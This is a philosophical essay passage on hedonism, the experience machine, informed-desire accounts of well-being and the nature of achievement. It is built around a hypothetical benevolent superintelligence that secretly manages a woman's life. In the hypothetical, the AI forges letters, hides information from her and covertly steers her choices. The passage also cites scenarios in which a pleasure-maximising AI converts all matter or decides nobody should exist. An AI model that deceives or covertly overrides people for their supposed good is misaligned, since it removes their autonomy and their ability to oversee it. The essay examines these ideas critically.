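Even if nearly everyone still preferred reality after researchers had allowed for every bias, a hedonist could ask where the preference came from, as Matthew Silverstein does in *In Defense of Happiness*. He first argues that almost everyone can want something for its own sake even though it isn't good for them. He imagines that tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly the whole world crave them. The smokers get no pleasure from smoking and don't understand why they want to smoke. They even refuse a cure, because they care only about the next cigarette. Silverstein concludes that they want to smoke for its own sake even though it does them no good.

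Silverstein then draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton to explain how we might have come to want reality. Desires grow stronger when they lead to happiness and weaker when they lead to unhappiness. Someone who takes up philosophy because she enjoys it can come to want it for its own sake, and will continue for a while even if the enjoyment stops. Silverstein adds an observation from Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, that people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to find it. We therefore learn to care about friends and projects, often more than about happiness. We also learn to care about reality, because deception nearly always ends in suffering.

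We learned our attachment to reality in a world where losing touch with it was painful, so we recoil from the experience machine even though its deception never hurts anyone inside. Silverstein concludes that our refusal doesn't contradict hedonism, because we formed the attachment behind it through its effects on our happiness. He also claims that all our desires can be traced to happiness in this way, and that the best explanation is that only happiness is good for us in itself.

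The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Silverstein must assume that pleasure is people's only motive, and that those who refuse the machine are a counterexample. This doesn't fully answer him, since he accepts that we want other things and explains how we came to want them. A better answer is that the origin of a desire doesn't settle what makes its object good. Suppose Ruth first practised her scales because her grandmother gave her a biscuit after each one. The biscuits explain why she began to care about music, but not what is good about it. Happiness could similarly have led us to care about reality, and we could still be right to care.

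The smokers don't show otherwise, because they can't make sense of their craving, while plenty of people could hear Silverstein's whole explanation and still want their friends to be real. His stronger claim, that all our desires lead back to happiness, needs more support than he gives it. He says in a note that happiness need only be a large part of the story of how we acquire desires, which leaves room for desires with other sources. Still, he has weakened the evidence from refusal by explaining why we would want reality even if it did nothing for our well-being.

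Roger Crisp, another prominent hedonist, defends the view similarly. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, lists him among the philosophers who suggest that our intuitions about the machine come from evolution or conditioning and that we should disregard them. One possible evolutionary explanation is that ancestors content to seem to have food, allies and healthy children would have left fewer descendants than those who wanted the real things. We would then have inherited the desire for reality whether or not it is good for us.

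But evolution explains our attachment to pleasure just as well as our attachment to reality. Pleasure encouraged our ancestors to eat and mate, and pain kept their hands out of the fire. If this kind of history discredits the belief that reality is good for people, it seems to discredit the belief that pleasure is good for them too, and the hedonist loses her own theory. She can reply that she doesn't need an inherited belief to know that toothache is bad, because she can tell from how it feels. That is a good reply about toothache, but it supports only the claim that pleasure and pain matter. Nearly everyone accepts that claim, and a hedonist also has to show that nothing else matters.

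Bramble tries to supply a reason for that further claim. Bramble defends the experience requirement, the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. Like hedonism, it implies that the forged letters are as good for Ruth as genuine ones that feel the same. Some people find the principle obvious. For everyone else, he offers this argument:

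1. If something could benefit or harm someone without affecting her experiences, it could do so even after her death.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm us after we are dead.

Conclusion: nothing can benefit or harm someone without affecting her experiences.

Bramble supports the second premise with the examples of artists such as Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who suffered from loneliness and illness and despaired because almost nobody appreciated their work. They dearly wanted people to appreciate it, and after their deaths a great many people did. If events after death could benefit someone, this success should mean that their lives weren't so unfortunate after all, but we still think they were. To support the first premise, he asks why someone would have to be alive to benefit from fame if she doesn't have to feel any effect of it. His own explanation is that death ends benefit and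 harm because it ends experience.

Bramble admits that posthumous benefits might exist but always be slight, though he can't think of a reason they would be. A more serious objection is that his first premise is plausible for fame and satisfied desires, which don't seem to require much from the person who has them, but less plausible for knowledge and friendship. Dead people know nothing and can't keep anyone company, so these goods end at death even if their value doesn't depend only on how they feel. A living person can also lack them without noticing, as Ruth does when she answers forged letters. Someone can therefore agree with Bramble about Van Gogh and still think that the forgery makes Ruth worse off.

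The experience requirement also does not by itself imply hedonism. Bramble assumes that if benefiting people consists in affecting their experiences, it consists in affecting their pleasures and pains. Kraut would disagree, because he counts experiences other than pleasure as good for us.

Bramble also denies that a hedonist has to recommend Nozick's machine. He thinks the pleasures of love are among the greatest, and that in practice they depend on someone actually loving you. People who only pretend to love you get small things wrong over the years. They are too patient, or they miss the moment when you need comforting, and your life feels different even if you never work out why. He suggests the machine might fail its user in the same way.

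As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Nozick stipulated that his machine provides the felt pleasure of loving and being loved, so this reply changes the case. Bramble accepts that plugging in would be best if a machine could work out the right behaviour, but he thinks we don't have a clear enough picture of how it would do so to trust our intuitions against plugging in. In the pleasure dome, however, the capacity premise guarantees that the manager can produce exactly the right look at the right moment.

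### Two lives that feel exactly alike

Crisp and the philosopher Eden Lin compare two complete lives that feel the same from the inside, one real and one illusory, and ask which is better for the person who lives it. Their question doesn't require anyone to enter or leave the machine. In Crisp's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, one person has a rich and pleasant life that includes writing a great novel and making scientific discoveries, and another has exactly the same experiences in a machine.

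Suppose Ruth lived to eighty-one with no superintelligence managing her life, while Clara spent her eighty-one years in a tank, where every experience she had matched one of Ruth's. One winter Ruth broke her wrist, and her friend the beekeeper came every morning to light her stove and complain about the mites in his hives. Clara saw the same stove and heard the same complaints, but no one was there. Ruth also spent three years teaching a clumsy boy to play a fugue, and Clara was just as proud of a boy who never existed. Both women died content, and neither ever suspected she was in a tank.

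The argument against hedonism then goes as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, two lives with the same pleasures and pains are equally good for the people who live them.
2. Ruth and Clara had the same pleasures and pains.
3. Ruth's life was better for Ruth than Clara's was for Clara.

Conclusion: hedonism is false.

A hedonist can't easily dispute the first premise, since Bramble more or less defines hedonism that way, and the second is part of the story, so the argument depends on the third. Status quo bias doesn't explain why people accept it, because nobody in the story gives up a familiar life for a strange one. Clara never lived outside the tank and Ruth never lived inside one, and the reader isn't choosing a life for herself. There is also no reason to worry that the machine might break down, because it worked until Clara died. She left no family behind, and Weijers and Nicholls (2018),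 in *Freebie Problem*, specify in their version of Lin's case that nobody cares about or depends on the person in the machine. Readers might still favour Ruth's life because it is more like their own, but that is a different bias, and De Brigard's results don't show that people have it.

In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) concludes that the experience machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't rule it out.

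Rowland tested something close to this comparison by giving 81 people recruited online a new version of Boris's choice, in which the two lives would be equally long and equally happy. This time 73 said that Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey had no option for saying the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a severe mistake. Rowland reasonably replies that he asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Indifferent people would also have split about evenly between the options.

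A more serious difficulty is the freebie problem, which gives Weijers and Nicholls their title. When two lives are equally happy, choosing the real one sacrifices no happiness, so even someone who is nearly certain of hedonism should choose it in case she is wrong. Suppose each life contains 100 units of pleasure, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that reality also counts. If it does, it is worth as much as 20 more units. The real life then has an expected value of 101 units and the illusory one 100, so a group of people like her would all choose reality.

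The comparison of Ruth and Clara partly avoids this problem, because readers have to judge which life was better, not which to bet on. Someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should answer that the two lives were probably equally good. The argument works only if readers judge that Ruth's life really was better. Rowland asked his participants what Boris should do, so we can't tell from their answers how many of them thought that.

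Hedonists can also say that those who favour Ruth are judging something other than well-being. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that the real life seems better because it contributes to the world, which makes it morally superior. Ruth did teach real children. But we can change the story so that doctors learned something from Clara's tank that helped just as many children, without her knowing. Many people would probably still think Ruth's life was better for her, and her contribution to the world wouldn't explain why.

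The other values that Silverstein mentions in *In Defense of Happiness* are harder to remove from the story. A life can be more admirable, or make fuller use of human abilities, without being better for the person who lives it. Ruth's life may be superior in both respects just because it was real. If so, no change to the story can make the two lives equal in those respects while one of them remains an illusion. A parent who would want Ruth's life for her daughter does seem to be thinking of the daughter's own good, but she might find it hard to distinguish that concern from wanting a daughter she can admire.

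Finally, a hedonist may not share the judgement. Bramble considers a machine like the one Frischmann and Selinger imagine, in which life feels exactly as it would have felt outside, and entering it seems to him no worse for you than staying out. He struggles to form clear intuitions about a pair like Ruth and Clara, partly because he is tempted to say that a single stream of experience belongs to a single person. That idea seems wrong, since cutting the power to the tank would have ended Clara's experiences but not Ruth's. But his reaction to the other machine shows that a philosopher can think carefully about these cases and still see no loss.

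### What is left of the welfare premise

The welfare premise ties well-being exactly to happiness, so anyone who thinks that Ruth's life was even slightly better for her than Clara's must reject it. That judgement is reasonable and survives the main objections to the original thought experiment, so the premise is probably false as it stands. A hedonist can still question what the judgement is about, or not share it.

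But the comparison keeps happiness equal, so it doesn't measure how much reality is worth. In the pleasure dome, the manager would make people far happier than they are now. Rowland thinks an experience machine could be better for someone who is alone, in constant pain and unable to improve her real life, even if reality is good for people. A critic can therefore reject the welfare premise and still conclude that the simulation version would be best for many people, particularly those with the worst lives.

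Hedonists also disagree about what the manager should produce. Bramble holds that a pleasure that repeats an earlier one adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes as a whole, though it may help someone towards new pleasures. On that view, a manager that gave Ruth the same jolt of pleasure every day for forty years would do very little for her. It would do better to give her music, friends and things to learn, or convincing imitations of them.

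In the managed-life version, the comparison counts mainly against the forged letters. Many people would say that Ruth has a better life if her brother writes the letters than if her manager does, even if she is equally happy either way. A defender of management can accept this and tell the manager to prefer the truth whenever it would make Ruth just as happy. Even someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should agree to that instruction, because following it wouldn't make her any less happy. But the instruction doesn't cover cases where the truth would make her sad, as honest letters from her brother in prison would.

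## What complete information would and would not tell the superintelligence

Suppose the manager stops forging letters and has to decide whether to give Ruth her brother's real letters. It knows what he will write about the food and the noise at night, which sentence will make her cry, and that she will sleep badly for eleven nights afterwards. If well-being were only happiness, knowing this would be enough to decide. But if hearing the truth from her brother is also good for her, the decision also depends on how many bad nights that is worth, and it isn't obvious that the manager knows this.

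"Perfectly informed" could mean three things. The manager might know every fact about causes and feelings, so that it can tell how any change would turn out and what each day would be like for Ruth. It might know what Ruth would want if she knew those facts. Or it might know what is truly good for her. The scenario plainly gives the manager the facts about causes and feelings. But the permission premise covers only someone who knows what is best for a person, so the argument for management needs a manager that knows what is good for Ruth.

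A hedonist sees no gap between the facts and Ruth's good, because she thinks Ruth's good is a fact about feelings. Someone who has given up the welfare premise needs another way to get from the facts to Ruth's good, and one influential approach is to ask what Ruth herself would want if she knew the facts. This should appeal to anyone who agrees with John Stuart Mill that each person knows her own interests best, since Ruth is still the judge and has only learned more.

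### What Ruth would want if she knew

We can be mistaken in what we want. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Full-information accounts of a person's good correct for this kind of mistake. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author trace the idea to Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of the actions open to him.

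Brandt turned the idea into a procedure in 1979. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the available relevant information and sees which of her desires survive. Those desires are rational, and the good is what she rationally desires. Suppose Ruth would want the conservatory post only because her father thought that people who teach children have failed at something else. If that desire faded once she had thought hard about where it came from, it would be no evidence that the post was good for her.

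Simply copying the wishes of a person's fully informed self causes a problem, which crazy88 and the co-author illustrate with a trip to the cinema. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up. Railton therefore asked, in 1986, what the informed self would want the actual self to want. On his view, Ruth's informed self becomes her adviser, and what is good for Ruth is whatever the adviser would recommend to her as she actually is.

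Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why it is attractive to tie a person's good to her own motivation. If her good had nothing to do with what moves her, it would be hard to see why she should take an interest in it. The account also seems to suit the manager, since a superintelligence could presumably work out what Ruth's adviser would say. But the adviser might disagree with the manager. The adviser knows about the lonely second winter at the conservatory and could still say that the post was worth it, while the manager hid the advertisement because of the loneliness alone.

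Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds a limit on what the adviser can want for Ruth. The adviser can't reasonably want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so its recommendations depend on what it could reliably convey to her. This is a problem for a manager that acts in secret. Ruth might rationally come to prefer staying where she is if someone could tell her about that winter, but her manager tells her nothing.

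### The same facts, described differently

Velleman (1988) objects to Brandt that the same facts can be represented in different ways, and that what we want may depend on the representation. The manager could tell Ruth that she would spend 140 evenings of the second winter alone, show her a film of one of those evenings in which she eats soup standing up, or give her a chapter by a good novelist in which the same evenings lead to the best playing of her life. All of these could be accurate, and she might want to apply after reading the chapter but not after watching the film.

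We can't choose between the film and the chapter by vividness, because both are vivid. To say which one Ruth should go by, we would need some view of what matters in her situation, which the account was supposed to give us. She could look at all of them, but then the order and emphasis might affect what she wants. So the manager knows a long list of wishes, one for each way of informing her. If it already favoured one answer, it could choose a presentation that produced that answer without lying.

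The account still gives a firm verdict in many cases. Nobody who understands that the glass contains bleach wants to drink it, however she learns this, and most of the manager's decisions about Ruth's bread and sleep are probably similar. The problem cases are the big choices, for which a perfectly informed adviser seemed most useful.

### The convent and the crowded house

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that such accounts are unworkable. As crazy88 and the co-author reconstruct it, his argument starts from the claims that some lives can't be judged without living them and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a simpler problem of the same kind, in which someone would prefer to be single if she married, and to be married if she stayed single.

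Suppose two lives are open to Ruth at 46. In one she enters a contemplative convent, prays seven times a day and talks for an hour after supper. In the other she fills a large house with pupils, lodgers and friends, and rarely eats with fewer than eight people. Her adviser has to know what it is like to live each life.

If the adviser lives the two lives one after the other, the order affects her scores. After thirty years in the convent, she finds the house exhausting, and gives the convent 9 out of 10 and the house 4. If she starts in the house, the convent feels like solitary confinement, and she gives the house 8 and the convent 3. Both lives average 6, but they are tied only if a point means the same to Ruth the nun as it does to Ruth the hostess. If the nun's points are worth twice as much, the convent is better, and if the hostess's are, the house is. The scores don't show which weighting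 is right, so comparing Ruth's possible lives raises the same problem as comparing the well-being of different people.

Sobel thinks the most plausible remedy is amnesia. The adviser lives in the convent, forgets it, lives in the house without that memory, and then gets all her memories back. He sees two problems with this. First, the woman who remembers both lives has a point of view that belongs to neither. She remembers the nun's prayers as someone who also misses the lodgers, and she can remember the nun's faith without sharing it. Second, the process might drive her mad. We could require that she stay sane, but perhaps nobody who came through it sane would be enough like Ruth to speak for her.

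In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) doubts that such an adviser makes sense. Norlin's (1995) review describes her example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. It takes a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully, and someone who could appreciate both would be such a chameleon that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer one. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), similarly says that the limits these accounts remove help to shape our capacity to value things as we do.

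Rosati also argues that Ruth might not care what the adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to understand how Ruth's bluntness hurts her friends, and if Ruth has little empathy, she may be indifferent to the adviser's wishes. Norlin compares Ruth to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate wants her to.

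Sobel's last worry is that the adviser might decide Ruth would be better off dead. After experiencing so many splendid lives, the adviser might see Ruth's ordinary life as we would see our own lives after a serious brain injury. The adviser's verdict would then reflect the contrast with those other lives more than anything wrong with Ruth's.

### What defenders can say

Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't demonstrate that the adviser is impossible, only that imagining one leads to difficulties. He also points out that her arguments apply only when "full information" means knowing everything. An account could instead be based on what Ruth would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. That seems sensible, but it gives up much of the manager's advantage. Although the manager would still be better than Ruth at predicting what she would want, information she could never take in would,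 on this account, have no bearing on what is good for her.

A defender can also say that Sobel asks for too much precision. Nobody has to live a life of untreated toothache to rank it below life in the convent. If some of Ruth's possible advisers prefer the convent and others the house, an account of her good could reasonably leave those two lives unranked.

The reply from crazy88 and the co-author is more ambitious. It concerns coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. Following a suggestion of Bostrom's, they imagine simulating many versions of a person, from different times and along different paths of development, and letting them vote and trade as a parliament. The parliament can include both the nun and the hostess, and nobody needs amnesia because no single member has to live every life. They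 admit that no member would have the experience to compare her life with all the others, that picking members at random might produce "a vote by the mad", and that the problem about being better off dead remains.

They can accept such flaws because the parliament is meant as a method of finding out what is good for a person, and a method, unlike a definition, doesn't have to be right every time. I think this is a fair defence of the parliament, but it assumes that there is something to find out. A manager that used the method would be relying on truths about Ruth's good that her informed wishes only help it detect.

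The philosopher David Enoch makes a related point using a watch. We check the battery because we want the watch to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, it makes sense to inform Ruth before consulting her if her wishes are a guide to something that doesn't depend on them. But if wanting a thing is what makes it good for her, we need another reason to prefer her informed wishes to the ones she has. *On the limits of idealized values* concludes that our hypothetical selves can't tell us what to value unless we choose to let them, and Ruth has never made that choice.

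### When no life is best

Perhaps the manager should set advisers aside and just ask which life is better for Ruth. Neither may be better, even though they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the convent for Ruth, such as a slightly better organ, would make it better for her than the house. It is hard to believe that an organ could settle a choice like this one, and if it can't, the two lives aren't equally good.

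The philosopher Joseph Raz treats this as a mark of incomparability. Chang thinks we can still compare such options, but that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her view, a person can then commit to one of them and so give herself a new reason to choose it.

One objection is that one life really is better and we can't see which. That is often a good explanation when people can't rank two lives, but it wouldn't apply to a manager that knew every truth about Ruth's good. If such a manager found no ranking, there would be none. It is hard to say whether it would find one. A hedonist may expect it to, since amounts of pleasure seem to fit on a single scale. But it is also hard to say whether the peace of a chapel at five in the morning is more or less pleasant than the laughter at a full table, and warming the chapel by one degree doesn't seem to settle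 the question.

If there is no best life for Ruth, the manager can't know which life is best, and the permission premise doesn't permit it to pick the convent over the house. It would still know that many other lives are clearly worse. It could rule those out and let Ruth choose among the rest, and the life she chose would be no worse for her than the one it would have chosen.

### Options that Ruth could not understand

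Ruth can at least picture the convent and the house. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would have options we could never have thought of and that our concepts hardly fit. A human can't give an example of such an option, so he imagines humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants would want.

In one of his stories, people may only act in ways that ants can recognise. When a fungus spreads, they may lead infected ants away but may not develop a treatment, and many colonies collapse. In another, people may do anything except change the ant hill. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that will never leave the Earth, although the ants might have liked to spread if they could have accepted slightly different hills.

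In the last story, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies the ants' behaviour and guesses what they would want if they understood what people understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this, and Conitzer isn't sure that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood it would no longer be an ant. This is a more severe form of Rosati's problem, since Ruth and the nun at least share a language and a childhood.

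Conitzer suggests that the council might end up maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, and adds that this decision would depend more on the council's own views about what is good for ants than on anything the ants want. A manager could choose the pleasure dome in the same way. If it couldn't work out what Ruth would think of options she can't understand, it might fall back on happiness because it can measure happiness.

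Conitzer sees no clear reason to believe that the gap between us and a superintelligence would be small enough for us to follow its reasoning, given enough time and help. He thinks quantum physics may even be evidence against it, since people still lack a good intuitive grasp of the subject after a century of work. The manager could also limit itself to trams and recipes, which Ruth understands perfectly well. But it would then be choosing the best life that makes sense to her, which may not be the best life it could give her.

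He also considers an AI that understands all of neuroscience but does not know what it is like to be human, like a scientist who knows everything about colour but has never seen red. That AI would also lack some of the facts about feelings. The pleasure dome scenario excludes this possibility only by stipulation.

### Whether knowledge brings good aims

These gaps would matter less if we could rely on any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what is good and pursue it. The philosophers Müller and Cannon suggested something like this about the AI that turns the world into paperclips. In their view, a mind that far surpassed us at everything would surpass us at ethics too, and would surely see that there are better things to do than make paperclips.

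Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI needs a standard for judging whether another goal would be better. Its standard is the number of paperclips, so it would nearly always judge giving up its paperclip goal to be a mistake. He allows for odd cases, such as a more powerful AI promising it a huge number of paperclips if it changes its goal. He argues that intelligence would bring good aims only if three disputed claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind can learn them, and any such mind that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but doesn't rule it out.

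Ruth's manager needs a little less than that, because it is benevolent by stipulation and will act on whatever it learns about her good. But there must still be truths about her good, and the manager must be able to discover them. Knowing every cause and feeling guarantees neither. Those truths might also be unwelcome. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if the right thing to do is to maximize pleasure, a superintelligence might convert all matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Metzinger's equally well-meaning machine decided that nobody should exist.

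Petersen (2016) defends the other side in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He argues that a goal like happiness is too complex to write into a program in advance, so an AI would have to learn it. But if the AI corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal. Petersen's solution is for the AI to seek coherence, adjusting its beliefs and aims to fit one another and treating none of them as fixed.

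Petersen then argues that a mind seeking coherence must consider both its present and future aims. A program can copy or divide itself, so it will see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant, and it will see itself as a successor of the people who made it. Its makers' aims therefore bear on what its own should be. Since their aims aren't sharply separate from other people's, it ends up trying to reconcile everyone's, which he thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is. He gives this about a 30% chance of being right.

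I think the weak point is the move from one person's aims to another's. Their aims can differ even if there is no sharp line between them, just as day and night do, and a machine could notice that it descends from its makers without caring much about what they wanted. Petersen accepts that coherence isn't enough by itself, because someone could coherently want as much suffering as possible.

Petersen's argument implies that a manager of the dome with the vague instruction to make people happy would have to find out what the instruction meant, and it would soon learn that Ruth wants letters from her actual brother. It might gradually come to care about more than happiness. But Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify in advance, and "keep this part of the brain active in this way" might be one of them. So his argument offers the least protection against the stimulation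 version.

### Whether we would like the advice

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) for the research organisation Forethought, argues that we should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on ethics and revise their values as they learn. These AIs would pursue whatever is objectively best, or a reasonable compromise among human values if nothing is. The post also discusses the worry that we might not care about what an AI discovers to be good. People may care about particular things without caring about the good in general. An environmentalist, for example, might still want to save forests after seeing a proof that something else matters more.

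Bentham's Bulldog has several replies. One is a deal in which ordinary human values govern the Earth and its surroundings, while the AIs use distant space for whatever is most valuable. Another is that the future could easily be awful without the AIs, with factory farms across the galaxy or vast numbers of digital minds whose interests nobody considers. A third is that human values will change greatly over long periods unless somebody locks them in, so the future could seem alien to us whether or not AIs decide it. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that few people believe in moral facts without caring about them.

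These replies do little to justify the manager of the dome. The deal would leave Ruth's town to ordinary values, so the AIs couldn't impose a dome there just because it was best. The comparison with an awful future is about galaxies, and Ruth would probably have a decent life without a manager.

The reply most relevant to the superintelligence comes from Bentham's Bulldog, who argues that you have reason to pursue what you would care about after further reflection. Similarly, if you would put down a drink on learning that it was poisoned, you already have a reason not to drink it. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if some things are objectively worth caring about, your idealised self would care about them.

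But the poison case is easy because the drinker already wants to stay alive and is only mistaken about what's in the glass. Telling Ruth that silence is best for her, when she loves a noisy house, is more like recommending the chocolate pie. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that if the claim is true, she ought to care about silence, whatever she cares about now. That may be right, and it would give Ruth a reason to change, but it wouldn't follow that someone else may change her life without telling her. The post envisages people testing the AIs on smaller decisions first and ideally keeping a legal way to take back control, but Ruth has had no chance to do either.

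## Achievement that someone else has arranged

Suppose the manager does find out what is good for Ruth, and achievement is part of it. The manager can give her a friend or a good night's sleep, but it can't give her an achievement, because that has to be her own work. It let one of her pupils struggle because it knew how much she would enjoy his success. If it also arranged for him to improve in the spring, her teaching may have had little to do with his progress, and she may be proud of something she didn't do. The objection from achievement is that someone could spend a whole life in the dome feeling successful without achieving anything.

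If achievement is good for people apart from how it feels, the welfare premise is false. How much the manager can do before the work stops being Ruth's depends on what an achievement is.

### Effort, skill and luck

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gave an influential account of achievement in her book *Achievement* (2015). Bradford (2016) explains in *Featured Philosop-her* that an achievement is a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product need not be worth anything. Hillary and Norgay's first ascent of Everest was a great achievement, even though standing on the summit does nobody any good. The process does have to be difficult, which is why going up by helicopter would hardly be an achievement. What is difficult varies from person to person, so tying his shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm.

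The competence condition rules out success that comes only from luck, such as winning the lottery, an example from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017). Bradford does allow some luck. The development of penicillin involved plenty of it, and so does winning a race against many good runners, but the people who succeeded still deserve credit. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016) reports that, in her book, people cause a result competently if they have enough justified true beliefs about how their actions bring it about. Beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more.

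Bradford holds that difficulty is purely a matter of effort, and that only effort above a certain intensity counts. Von Kriegstein objects that this view leaves too little room for skill. It implies that Michael Phelps's Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for him than swimming a mile within an hour is for a third-grader.

Thomas Hurka puts more weight on how complicated a task is. In *Games and the Good*, a two-part paper by Hurka and Tasioulas (2006), he defines achievement as realizing a goal in the world with a justified belief that one would do so. He regards it as the practical counterpart of knowledge, and thinks that people in Nozick's machine lack both. He thinks the best achievements contain many smaller ones. In his simple model of this, each goal that someone achieves without luck is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it.

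Suppose a mountain has a lower ridge and an upper wall, each with two hard pitches (a pitch is about a rope's length of climbing). The four pitches are worth 1 unit each. The ridge and the wall are worth 3 each because each depends on two pitches, and the summit is worth 7 because it depends on all six other goals. These seven goals total 17 units, while climbing seven unconnected boulders would total 7. Hurka says the numbers are artificial, and he would add value for variety and precision. The model also helps explain difficulty, because a more complicated plan can go wrong in more places and takes more skill to carry out.

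Bradford thinks difficulty depends on effort rather than complexity. A conversation in one's native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead is simple but hard. Hurka, who ties difficulty to complexity, admits that he can't explain what brute strength adds to the value of weightlifting. If Bradford is right, a manager could give a beginner as great an achievement on a modest hill as an expert gets on a famous one, provided that both try equally hard. If Hurka is right, it would do better to train the beginner for a longer and more intricate route.

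Bradford and Hurka also seem to disagree about unlikely successes. A climber who gives herself one chance in five of reaching the summit has no justified belief that she will succeed. If she reaches it anyway, Bradford can call it an achievement, but Hurka's definition appears to exclude it.

### One climb in four versions

Ines, a surveyor in Ruth's town, remembers climbing that mountain alone. It took her eleven hours, she almost failed to get past a crack near the top, and she drank a flask of tea on the summit.

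Suppose the climber only dreamt that she reached the summit. She gets no credit for causing the ascent, because it never happened. She did not act competently either, since nearly everything she believed about what she was doing was false, and most of the difficulty is gone, because a dreamed struggle takes little real effort. If she were instead in a simulation where she had to work out the route herself and could get it wrong, the effort and some of the skill would be real. That would be like finishing a very hard computer game, which may well be an achievement, though she would be mistaken in thinking she had climbed a mountain.

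Suppose she climbs the real mountain with a secret rope, too fine for her to see or feel. At the crack, the manager uses it to take a third of her weight. Without this help, she would have fallen. She may lose none of the difficulty in Bradford's sense, because she tries as hard as she would have without the rope. But she loses competence at the crack, because she falsely believes that her grip and footwork were enough to get her up. If the rope helped for only ten metres out of six hundred, she may still have enough true beliefs for the climb as a whole to count as an achievement, but she wouldn't if it pulled her from the first step.

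Ines also shares the causal credit with the manager, and it isn't obvious how much she keeps. If we leave the pitch with the crack out of Hurka's model, her climb is worth 14 units instead of 17. But if someone who needed lifting over one pitch doesn't count as having climbed the wall or reached the summit, her climb is worth only 6. Climbers tend to take the stricter view, and someone who has hung on the rope usually wants to go back and do the pitch again. A partner holding a tight rope would have helped Ines just as much, but she would have known about the help, and the two of them could have called it their climb.

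In the next case there is no rope, but the manager chose the mountain. It left a guidebook open at the right page because it knew that Ines was certain to get up this one, since the crack was just within her reach and the storm would hold off until evening. Although her success is certain, Ines still struggles for eleven hours, makes every move herself and knows how she is doing it, so she keeps the difficulty, the competence and the causal credit for the climb. Ruth does much the same as the manager when she picks pieces that her pupils can only just play.

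Ines loses the credit for judging which mountain she could climb, which is part of mountaineering. The loss is small on one climb, but it adds up. If the manager chooses all her mountains for twenty years, she will make every climb herself and never fail, and she will probably conclude, wrongly, that she is an excellent judge of mountains.

Ines would lose more if the manager also planned the route and she only followed it. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, describe warehouse workers who walk a path that an algorithm has planned. The workers put in plenty of physical effort but have no chance to use creativity or foresight. Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation opens an "achievement gap" in this way, as machines take over the parts of a job that people could take credit for. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024) replies that automation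 can also spread achievements or replace them with others, and that people who become subservient to an AI suffer from an autonomy gap instead. An autonomy gap seems to describe Ines's loss better when the manager only picks her mountain. She can take credit for the climb, but she had less say in her own life than she thought.

Finally, suppose that Ines chose the mountain herself, and the manager watched the whole climb, ready to rescue her, but never had to. She loses nothing, because her own climbing got her to the top. This is true even if the manager would have carried her there after a slip. She could still have failed if the manager would only have lowered her to the ground. If she had known about the manager, the climb would have taken less nerve and so been a little easier, as it is for anyone who knows that mountain rescue is on call.

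### Real challenges and real failures

The manager could help people achieve things without dreams or secret ropes. It could offer them hard tasks, stay out of the way and let them fail. Hurka says that a good game has to be neither too hard nor too easy, and a manager with complete information could find that balance for each person.

People can also keep achieving things that a machine does better. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the best human player now faced "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), doesn't think Lee's despair is justified, because most of the value of playing well lies in the games themselves, not in being the best. Nobody thinks less of a sprinter because a fighter jet is faster. Chess programs have been stronger than any human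 for over twenty years, and in that time chess has become more popular and players have learned new openings from the programs.

But chess programs don't help people during a game. A player who secretly gets her moves from one is cheating and knows it, whereas Ines, on her rope, doesn't know she is being helped. So the chess example supports the manager only if the manager also refrains from helping people while they are trying to achieve something.

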